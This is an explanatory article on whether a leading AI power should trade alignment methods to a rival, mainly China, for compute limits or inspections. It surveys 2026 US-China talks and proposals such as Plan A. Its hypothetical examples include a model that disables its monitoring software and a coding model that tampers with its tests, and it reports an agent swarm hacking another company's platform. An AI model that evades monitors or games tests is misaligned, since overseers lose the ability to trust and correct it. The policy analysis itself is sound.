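# Sharing AI alignment advances with a rival in exchange for restraint or transparency

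## What is being offered, and what is asked in return

Conditional sharing of AI alignment advances is a proposed bargain between AI competitors. The competitor that is ahead (the leader) shares what it has learned about making advanced AI systems safe, but only if the one behind (the trailing rival) accepts limits on its own AI development or lets outsiders examine it. The competitors could be companies, but people mostly have the United States and China in mind. Firms in those two countries make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

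In a hypothetical case, researchers at an American company notice that their newest model, when working alone on long tasks, switches off its monitoring software about once in a thousand tasks because the monitor slows the work down. After some months, they find a change to training that reduces the rate to once in a hundred thousand. A Chinese company trains its models in much the same way and sees the same behaviour, but has no fix. With the American company's consent, the US government offers the method to the Chinese government. In return, for two years China would bar its developers from training a model with more computing power than the largest Chinese training run so far, and would let American inspectors visit its big data centres to check.

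China would get safer models in exchange for slowing its AI development somewhat. The United States would get a slower competitor and part of the benefit of the safety methods it shared, since a Chinese model that evades its monitors could hurt Americans too. Most of the disagreement about such bargains comes from this shared risk, because a leader that withholds the method leaves itself exposed along with its rival.

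### Alignment and shared risk

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems instead of writing out their behaviour as rules. Training roughly means letting a system try things and strengthening whatever scores well, so the system can learn behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. For example, a programming model rewarded whenever its code passes the tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. An alignment advance is a method or finding that makes such failures rarer or shows whether they are happening.

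Alignment in this sense is different from capability, which is how much a system can do, although the two overlap because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. Alignment also does not make a system benevolent. For example, a well-aligned surveillance system watches exactly the people its owner wants watched. So a leader that helps a rival with alignment makes the rival's systems more dependable for every purpose the rival has, including purposes the leader dislikes.

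The reason to help a rival is shared risk, the chance of a catastrophe that harms both sides whichever of them causes it. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could attack computer networks anywhere, and a faulty military system could start a war that neither government wanted. The first kind of failure has already happened on a small scale. Lim and Kok report that in July 2026 an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, another company's platform where developers share open AI models.

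A leader can sometimes reduce the risk of a shared catastrophe more by making a rival's systems safer than by perfecting its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's systems have a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe over some period, and the rival's have a 10% chance. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%. Making the leader's systems perfectly safe would lower the total only to 10%, while halving the risk from the rival's systems would lower it to 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9%. This calculation assumes that the rival would not respond to safer models by using them more intensively and in more dangerous settings. The case against free sharing relies heavily on doubts about that assumption.

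Not every alignment failure is a shared risk. A Chinese chatbot that flatters its users or gives them bad medical advice harms mainly those users, so the leader would have little reason to care whether the rival had a fix.

### What the leader could offer

The bargaining depends most on whether the leader can withhold what it is offering from a rival that has given nothing in return, and on whether it can take it back if the deal collapses.

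AI companies already publish part of their alignment research, and a trailing rival can read it on the same day as everyone else, so the leader can't offer those findings in exchange for restraint or transparency. The only leverage the leader gets from publishing is that it can promise to continue or threaten to stop.

Most people picture the advance being shared as an unpublished method, such as the training change in the invented case. A leader can keep a method secret for a while, but probably not for very long, because its core may fit on a few pages, many employees may know it, and some of them will change jobs. The rival may also steal it or work it out alone. Once the rival has learned the method, the leader can't take it back. The method also might not work for the rival, since a technique tuned to one company's models and data can need a good deal of rework before it helps with another's.

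Tests and evaluation tools detect misbehaviour but do not correct it. A typical test puts a model in a staged situation, such as one where it could apparently cheat unnoticed, and records what it does. A leader can keep its tests fairly secure by running them itself on the rival's model and sharing only the results. If it hands over the tests, the rival can copy them and train its models to pass them, so a good score is no longer evidence of good behaviour. The leader cannot undo that, but it can write new tests, so it loses less than it would by sharing an alignment method.

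A leader might also lend engineers to its rival. Much of what makes a training method work is never written down, such as which settings to try first and what early signs of trouble look like. Because engineers carry this knowledge with them, the leader can limit how much it shares by choosing whom to send and for how long. It can call them home if relations worsen, but the rival keeps whatever they have taught. The engineers also see much of the rival's work, which makes their help a mild form of inspection and may make the rival reluctant to accept it.

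The easiest offer to withdraw is access to an aligned model without the method that produced it. The leader runs the model on its own computers, the rival sends it questions and tasks, and the leader can end access in an afternoon. This holds only while the leader keeps the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, because a copy of that file is as hard to recall as a method. Even without the weights, the rival can use the model's answers to train its own, a process called distillation. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this to American models in "malicious campaigns". China called the accusation groundless. Access also leaves the rival dependent on the leader's rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts how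 Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that when the company tried to defend itself with closed American models in July, their safeguards blocked the work, and his team used an open Chinese model instead.

Before making any of these offers, a government would have to obtain what it planned to share. In the United States, private companies do much of the work on frontier models and own what they learn from it. These companies have so far had no part in the official talks, a gap that Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed out to Lim and Kok.

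### What the leader could ask for

The side sharing alignment advances could ask its rival for restraint or transparency. Restraint means that the rival accepts limits on its own AI development, and transparency means that it lets the other side see its AI work.

The simplest form of restraint is a limit on compute, the processing done by the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The limit could apply to either the size of a single training run or the number of chips in a country's data centres. It appeals to negotiators because chips and power lines are harder to hide than ideas, but it becomes less effective over time as developers learn to get more out of the same hardware.

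A further difficulty with China is that the United States already restricts its compute unilaterally. It limits which chips China may buy, and on 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it tightened the rules again. The new measures cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, Roytburg reports. An American negotiator who proposed a compute cap would be asking Beijing to accept a version of the restrictions it most wants to end, and might well have to offer some relief from the export controls as well as any alignment method.

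The rival might agree to slow down, for example by testing each model for a fixed period before release, or by waiting before it lets a new model help build the next one. This kind of restraint is vaguer and leaves more room for argument about what counts as a release or as help.

Inspections are the most demanding form of transparency. Inspectors could visit data centres, examine training records or test models before release, and they would also learn things unrelated to safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who valued even ordinary talks because they show Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable. Chu also spoke of exploiting those vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to treat an inspection clause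 as a request to spy.

The rival gives up much less if it agrees only to report incidents. It says when one of its systems has escaped control or done serious damage, and otherwise keeps its work to itself. The weakness, Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), is that notification helps only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject for talks is what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

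Lastly, the leader might ask for matching disclosure, in which the rival shares its own alignment research. A country that is behind in capability may still have found something useful about safety, so this is the one request that could give the leader alignment research in return for its own, though it would gain almost nothing if the rival has found little.

A leader that shares an alignment method with a rival cannot take it back, but the rival can break a compute cap or turn inspectors away at any time. This is one reason to split such an exchange into stages. Access to a hosted model is a more even trade for a cap, because the leader can withdraw access if the rival stops complying.

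### The talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

Accounts differ on when the two governments agreed to talk about AI. Chow writes that they agreed after the May summit in Beijing, whereas Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed a dialogue there but did not formalise it. Talks began in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees Chinese economic policy, in New York. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI, and Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

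Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments then announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their texts nearly match, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence". It also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version has "in November 2026"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary that draws on people involved in the Chinese negotiations, 玉渊谭天 expected the November round to cover which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what follows if it fails to.

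It is unclear whether that round took place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and AI did come up there. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that the two sides favoured "minimum guardrails" and had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent announced an understanding that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. But Abiri's article, published five days after the summit, still describes the next round as due in November, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session since.

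Neither government appears ever to have publicly offered to exchange alignment advances for restraint or transparency. The closest thing to such an offer is Bessent's remark on 10 November that he expected the two countries to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both countries would then share evaluation know-how, but he did not tie the exchange to any limit on development. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that he has also called for more transparency between the two countries, again without saying what would be given in return.

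Both governments have been less receptive to restraint. Trump wrote in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Several pieces of the bargain are already under discussion, but nobody in either government has publicly linked them.

People disagree about what a leader should do with an alignment advance. Some would trade it, because they think safety knowledge is one of the few things a leader has that a rival might want badly enough to slow down for. Others would give it away, because the rival would be running systems that could harm everyone while the two sides negotiated. Still others would keep it, fearing that a rival with better-behaved AI will move faster, deploy more widely and close the gap.

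## The case for sharing only in return for restraint or openness

The argument for conditional sharing begins with how few things a leader can safely offer a rival. Chips would help the rival train bigger models, money would buy it chips, and access to a powerful model would let it train its own model on that model's answers. If the rival broke its word, the leader would have strengthened a competitor. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) warned that a state might leave an agreement and keep the computing power and model weights others had shared.

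An alignment advance is less dangerous to give to a rival that then breaks the deal. Suppose China accepted the American fix for models that switch off their monitors, then broke the compute cap it had agreed to in return. The United States would have lost some leverage, but Chinese models would still switch off their monitors less often, which would make Americans somewhat safer.

The leader still has reason to want something in return, because a method makes the rival's models safer only if the rival uses it. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared alignment to seat belts and airbags, which add to the price of a car. Aligning a powerful system may take extra money, compute and time, and he thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) while going as fast as possible. A Chinese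 company hurrying to catch up might leave out an American fix because it added two months to training. Restraint would make the company somewhat less rushed, and transparency would let the leader check whether it had used the fix.

Current alignment methods may also fail on future models. O'Keefe wrote that nobody has a strong guarantee that known methods will work for AI agents smarter than humans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two to work on alignment. Sharing a current method helps with current models, but the leader also needs time to find methods for later ones. It can take that time without losing its lead only if the rival slows down too, and a rival that expects to get the current method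 without giving anything in return has no reason to slow down in exchange for it.

Holding out for a deal is a gamble, though, since the rival may refuse. In the earlier illustration, giving the method away cut the total risk of a shared catastrophe from 11.8% to 6.9%. Suppose a deal would also slow both sides down, cutting the leader's risk from 2% to 1% and the rival's from 10% to 3%. The total would then be 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or about 4%. If the rival refused and the leader kept the method, the total would stay at 11.8%. With these numbers, a conditional offer is better than giving the method away only if the rival is more than about 63% likely to accept. A leader that planned to share even after a refusal would risk much less, but a rival that guessed this plan would refuse.

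### Proposals that pay in chips, access or money

Several writers have proposed rewarding countries for making AI safer, but most would offer rewards other than safety knowledge. O'Keefe, in one of the most detailed plans, proposes a club of states, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would hold the most capable AI models to common safety standards. Members might test models for dangerous abilities before release, and would monitor large cloud computing providers to find out who was training such models.

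Members would get a share of AI's benefits in return, such as subsidised access to models, computing capacity to run them, or cash. They would also work together to keep AI chips and large amounts of cloud computing from states outside the club. O'Keefe thinks this threat is credible because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

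Each member would write the standards into its own law, a looser arrangement than direct regulation by an international body. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would use their intelligence services to look for violations. The club could expel a state that broke the rules, and expulsion would cut that state off from frontier chips and software. O'Keefe borrows loosely here from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

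The plan is weakest against China, the rival that matters most. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join the club, and he notes that it is trying to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, he writes, excluding it would seriously weaken the club. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has the same problem because it also relies on chips as the reward. Under that proposal, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

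*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveys a wider range of rewards. A country could share the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, or some of the money those systems earn, and it could make any of these conditional on compliance with safety protocols. The report does not propose a single treaty or enforcer.

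Its list of resources includes information about training algorithms and procedures, which could cover an alignment method but could equally cover ways to make models more capable. But Dennis and colleagues mostly envision sharing with low- and middle-income countries that have little AI industry, and they count China, along with the United States, among the states that would share. *Sharing the AI Windfall* applies the idea more directly to American strategy, and suggests that the United States could use money or monitored access to its private models to win international agreements. That is closer to a bargain with a rival, but the United States would still be offering wealth and access rather than alignment advances.

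All of these proposals treat safety as a burden on the country that receives the reward. O'Keefe says openly that the benefits compensate states for the cost of regulation. In a trade of alignment advances, by contrast, the leader would supply the safety and the rival would offer restraint or transparency in return. Such a trade can work only if the rival wants safer models enough to give something up for them. A Chinese developer might, because a system that escaped from a Chinese data centre could do a lot of damage in China before it reached anyone else.

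### What Amodei asks of China

Amodei's 2026 essays are a useful place to check whether anyone is offering such a trade, because he runs a company that does alignment research and has written at length about what the United States should do about China. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include a ban on AI-powered repression. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join.

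That essay discusses sharing safety knowledge only among coalition members. Amodei suggests that their regulators could learn from each other how to measure and reduce AI's risks. He does not offer this knowledge to China, which would have to change how it governs to qualify. The Toda Peace Institute, which works on peace and security policy, objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance must extend beyond one democratic coalition.

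Amodei's September essay was more open to cooperation with Beijing. He argued that AI companies should slow down, first within democracies and then worldwide. The United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments and verify their compliance. But in passages that Shultz (2026) quotes and criticises in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei wrote that the slowdown should go no further than the American lead allows. If American companies waited longer than that, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead, run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and perhaps gain military dominance.

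To protect the lead, he would sell China no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, crack down on unauthorised distillation and strengthen security at American AI companies. Stronger security would also make unpublished alignment methods less likely to leak. Shultz adds that in a television interview Amodei conceded only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

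*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) summarizes the Chinese part of its plan as coordination on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That summary includes no offer of alignment advances. China would mainly gain American restraint from coordination, so each country would slow down in return for the other slowing down. Amodei does hope that safety methods will spread through publication, and he writes that other companies can adopt technical safety innovations once someone has published them. Chinese companies could therefore adopt them too, without conditions.

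### Plan A and total research transparency

Of the proposals here, only Plan A would have the leader give alignment knowledge to its rival as part of a deal. Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China, set out in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published Plan A in July and stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040.

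The two countries would promise each other to forbid the very fast progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research, and to accept what the plan calls total research transparency. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes this as a rule that anyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment an AI researcher can run. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's interview, lists architectures, training methods and alignment techniques among the things that frontier training centres would publish.

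Although both sides would make the same promises, the United States would give up more because it has more to reveal. Cotra supports the idea but concedes, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the United States would have to give up a huge part of its lead over China and that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets. Kokotajlo sees the loss of the American lead partly as a benefit. He wants other companies and countries to catch up because he fears a world in which a few chief executives, or one president, control all the most capable AI systems.

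Each country would regulate its own companies and check what the other country's companies were doing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first checking equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars. The equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

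The penalty for abandoning the deal would be the loss of new data centres. Each country would build its new centres where the other could threaten them. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its machines before the other side could seize them, and the race would restart with roughly the computing power that existed before the deal. Without this arrangement, years of construction under the deal would make a renewed race much faster than the original.

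Cotra's own work suggests why a leader might ask for so much openness. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and ran a months-long review of the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta volunteered to take part. METR had to give them a clear reason for each question, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. An American inspector with a list of agreed questions could hardly expect more candour from a Chinese developer than METR got from these volunteers, and would probably miss any problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

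Even Plan A would publish alignment advances together with the research that makes models more capable, rather than trade them separately. A government that wanted both safer Chinese models and a lasting American lead would get only the first. If China cheated, the United States could only stop publishing new research and trigger the destruction of the data centres. A formal model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager includes the narrower exchange, in which a leader shares knowledge in return for restraint, but none of these policy proposals is built on that exchange. A strong case for conditional sharing therefore has to draw on plans that were mostly designed to offer something else in return.

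Plan A's team puts the chance that something like the plan happens at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%.

### The missing decision procedures

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that Plan A contains only half of a deal. The plan explains in detail how each government would see the other's computing power and how each could destroy it, but has almost nothing on how they would decide together which uses to allow.

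The critic's main example comes from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results with continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills while in use. That could be very profitable, but it would undermine safety checks that rely on studying a model before release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the scenario, a practice is banned when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

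The critic replies that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure that is supposed to give different results from a contest of strength. A government would want to know what steps would come between the first disagreement and the destruction of its most valuable investments. The critic also doubts that anyone could devise those steps, because a rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

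A member of the Plan A team answered that they had discussed how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The team member added that even without one, research transparency and the threat to data centres would greatly improve on the present, and governments could work through disputes case by case. Kokotajlo has compared the relationship he has in mind to that of the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. They distrusted and spied on each other, but their staffs were in constant contact about what each would do next.

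That answer shows that the plan might work once it was running, but the critic also argues that it would be hard to get governments to sign. The danger of an AI takeover is diffuse and uncertain, whereas joining Plan A would expose a government to a definite new danger, that its main rival could wreck its economy. The warning signs would also be less clear than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that an AI project had become dangerous.

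The objection is weaker against a smaller bargain. If China agreed to a two-year compute cap in return for one alignment method, the two governments would have settled the main question before they signed. They would still need a way to settle disputes over whether a training run broke the cap, or whether the United States had held back part of the method. But if they failed to resolve a dispute, the exchange would end and no one's data centres would be destroyed, so each side could reasonably sign with some of the procedures missing.

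### The containment objection

Beijing may also read a request for restraint as an attempt to keep China behind for good. The reaction to Amodei's September essay shows how this can happen. He wrote that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, called the argument "hostile" and "groundless", and found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation on the pace of AI while restricting its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors.

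Both were speaking to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) relayed its report in English. Their comments are better evidence of how Chinese state media would present an American offer than of what Chinese negotiators would accept. Both speakers were also reacting to proposed restrictions that came with no offer to share an alignment method with China.

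Still, China has reason to suspect that the United States wants to slow its AI progress. Anthropic has argued that the present task for America and its allies is largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy of slowing China's AI progress to the export controls of October 2022. With those controls still in place, Beijing could reasonably see an alignment method as too little in return for accepting a compute cap as well. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the general dangers of benefit sharing, since a powerful country could use shared benefits to push a weaker one into policies against its own interests.

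The most convincing reply to the charge of containment is to make the limits mutual. Plan A would also restrain American companies, open up their research and let Chinese companies catch up, so it would be odd to call it containment. Xiang complained about one-sided restrictions and also said that AI development needs global cooperation. The leader could instead ask for transparency alone, which would not slow China down, although inspections would raise suspicions of spying.

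Mutual limits would not help if China saw no need for a deal. The critic of Plan A estimates that American models are about eight months ahead, but points out that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, among other areas. A rising power that does not expect to lose might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat. The Plan A team member replied that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that if China did catch up, the United States would become more interested in one. An alignment method might appeal to China in either case, because even a country that expects to win the race would need its own models to behave as intended.

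Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. An invitation to match limits that American companies already obeyed would be harder to dismiss as containment. But the United States would have given up some of its lead before China had promised anything, and Amodei would accept a slowdown only as long as that lead. By the critic's estimate, Beijing would have about eight months to respond.

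## The case for sharing without conditions

Negotiating a bargain takes time, during which the rival keeps training and running models without the alignment advance. Supporters of unconditional sharing think this delay is reason enough to ask for nothing in return. Because those models could harm both countries, a US government that withheld a working method would prolong a danger to Americans. The argument rests on the leading country's self-interest and doesn't require a duty to help a rival.

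Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz made a prominent version of this case in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, published about two weeks before Xi's state visit. They wanted the two governments to declare that alignment and control research should be public, and to commit to publishing their latest work. (Control research looks for ways to contain a model that may be misaligned.) They also proposed an emergency line for AI incidents and a working group on slowing AI development. The September agreement between Trump and Xi included the emergency line but no commitment to publish.

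The report's central claim is that better alignment gives no country or company a long-term competitive advantage. Keeping the best technique secret only makes it more likely that somebody else will build a model nobody can control. Better alignment might still win a company customers for some months, until others catch up.

The Center for American Progress also considers what would happen if only the United States published. It concludes that some safety practices might still be worth sharing with the whole world, including China, because sharing them would make Chinese models less likely to escape control. It leaves Washington to choose which practices to share.

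Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar view by studying arms races. They argue that a race to superintelligence could end with the United States losing to China, with a war, or with humans losing control of AI. No state wants its rivals to lose control, so every state has a reason to spread solutions to alignment, including those it finds itself. As a precedent, they cite the United States sharing nuclear-weapon locks with the Soviet Union.

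Their first danger gives a leader some reason not to share, because sharing could help a rival overtake it. The self-interest argument is therefore strongest for methods that do a lot to keep systems under control and little to make them more powerful. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, a compute cap obtained in exchange for an alignment method would become less useful over time, though the method might become outdated too.

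### Chinese models in American hands

The United States could get some of the benefit directly, because Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. The Center for American Progress suggests that publishing without reciprocation could be worthwhile if Chinese developers built American safety research into these models. An American hospital running one of them would then have a system less likely to switch off its monitoring software, even though no American regulator had a say in how the Chinese company trained it.

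Sharing would affect many people. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. In August, seven of the ten most-used models there were Chinese and open-weight.

Delay also does more harm when a model's weights are open. A company that runs a model on its own computers can improve the safeguards later, but it can't change copies that other people have downloaded. If an American method reached a Chinese developer a month after it released a model's weights, the method would help only with the next version.

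The main weakness of this argument is that users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has a reason to do so, but a hospital has no reason to remove training that stops a model from disabling its monitors. The argument therefore works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, also told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can let it open files or run code. A better training method would not fix careless decisions about what a model is allowed to do.

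The most powerful Chinese models may not stay open. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Alibaba has kept the stronger version of its latest flagship closed. American users would get less direct benefit from a safer model if it were closed, but they would still be better off if it were less likely to escape.

### Keeping safety out of the bargaining

Several writers oppose bargaining over safety because they think it would damage safety work. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also warn each other about new threats and share methods for detecting dangerous abilities.

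Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. But he thinks officials can often tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. Without such conversations, each government will assume the other is ignoring safety to win.

He insists that the talks must not become a place to bargain, with China doing more on safety in return for looser American chip controls. Making AI safe takes sustained effort on a problem that keeps changing, and he doubts that a government would do it well as a half-hearted concession. If that trade is all Chinese officials want, he writes, the United States should walk away.

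Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, similarly argues that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". She wants each side to know enough about the other's fears, and what the other is doing about them, that neither can use suspicion as an excuse for reckless speed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the two countries should exchange best practices on subjects including alignment. They rule out any arrangement in which one side adopts a safety measure only because the other makes a concession.

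Sheehan's worry about half-hearted effort applies less to trading an alignment method for a compute cap than to offering China incentives to take safety seriously. A developer can run safety tests without real effort, and outsiders may struggle to tell. But a Chinese company that resents a compute cap can still obey it, and inspectors can check. The worry would still matter if China accepted the method as part of a package and then never used it.

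A package deal would also expose safety work to unrelated disputes. If Washington and Beijing had tied an alignment exchange to trade terms, Beijing could have suspended the exchange when Washington tightened its chip rules in November. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls in separate talks.

### What they would not share

Advocates of sharing without conditions do not propose publishing everything. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered different kinds of openness separately. He wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it does not spill over too much into other kinds.

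He was much more doubtful about sharing algorithms and source code, because that could narrow the gap between competitors and leave the leader no time to pause. He imagined a safety mechanism that needed six months of work after the rest of the system was finished. A leader only two months ahead would lose its lead by doing that work. Sharing an alignment method that also revealed how to build stronger models could therefore make everyone less safe.

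Openness about safety can also help the leader find its own mistakes. Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. If Chinese researchers found that a published American method failed in some situation, Americans could learn from that. But Bostrom also warns that systems built from the same code and algorithms might all contain the same flaw. Systems could also share a flaw if every developer copied one alignment method.

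Sheehan offers a rough test for what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. The test is harder to apply to real research because nobody can measure both effects that precisely. He also warns that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to create it. When the details are too risky to share, he suggests that the two countries discuss only their general approach to testing.

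*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives further reasons to be selective. Cooperation on safety research might advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm, and these risks vary by research area. The Center for American Progress limits its proposal to alignment and control, and wants American companies to keep guarding their other technology against Chinese attempts to obtain it.

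The proposals also differ on who should see the research. The Center for American Progress wants to publish it, which would make it available to everyone and could not be undone. Sheehan would keep sensitive exchanges between governments, so Washington could choose what to reveal and could stop later. Neither proposal asks for restraint in return, but only publication would also help developers in other countries.

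### What the leader gives up

If the leader shares its method freely, it can no longer trade it for restraint. In the earlier illustration, free sharing cut the risk of a shared catastrophe to 6.9%, whereas a deal, assumed to begin at once, would have cut it to about 4%.

Suppose instead that the figures cover two years, that the risk is spread evenly over them, and that the rival is certain to accept after a year of talks. Both sides would face the original level of risk during that year, so the total over two years would be about 8%, which is worse than giving the method away on the first day. With these numbers, even a certain deal is better than free sharing only if the talks take less than about nine months.

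The result depends heavily on how well the rival uses the method it is given. If the method cut the rival's risk from 10% to only 7.5%, instead of to 5%, the leader could justify negotiating for about sixteen months. But governments can easily take that long. Washington and Beijing held their first meeting on AI about four months after the May summit. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), neither side agreed to slow anything down when Xi came to Washington that month.

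A leader that publishes its alignment methods can still seek restraint in other ways. The Center for American Progress also wants talks about slowing AI development, but does not make publication depend on them. The United States could offer to slow its own companies if China did the same. But it would already have given away the inducement that would strengthen China least if a deal collapsed. That loss matters less if China would not have believed a threat to withhold the methods.

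### Whether the rival would use it or return the favour

Rendall and colleagues think that if one state solves alignment and shares the solution, others will probably adopt it. But they also write that building very capable AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so rivals may still leave out the methods that take more time and effort.

Chinese AI companies have recently taken some safety measures that no treaty required, which gives some grounds for optimism. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that developers had published safety reports with only 3.6% of them. More recently, Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced another model's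 hacking ability. But a company gives up little by commissioning a test, so these examples are weak evidence that Chinese developers would accept a method that added months to training.

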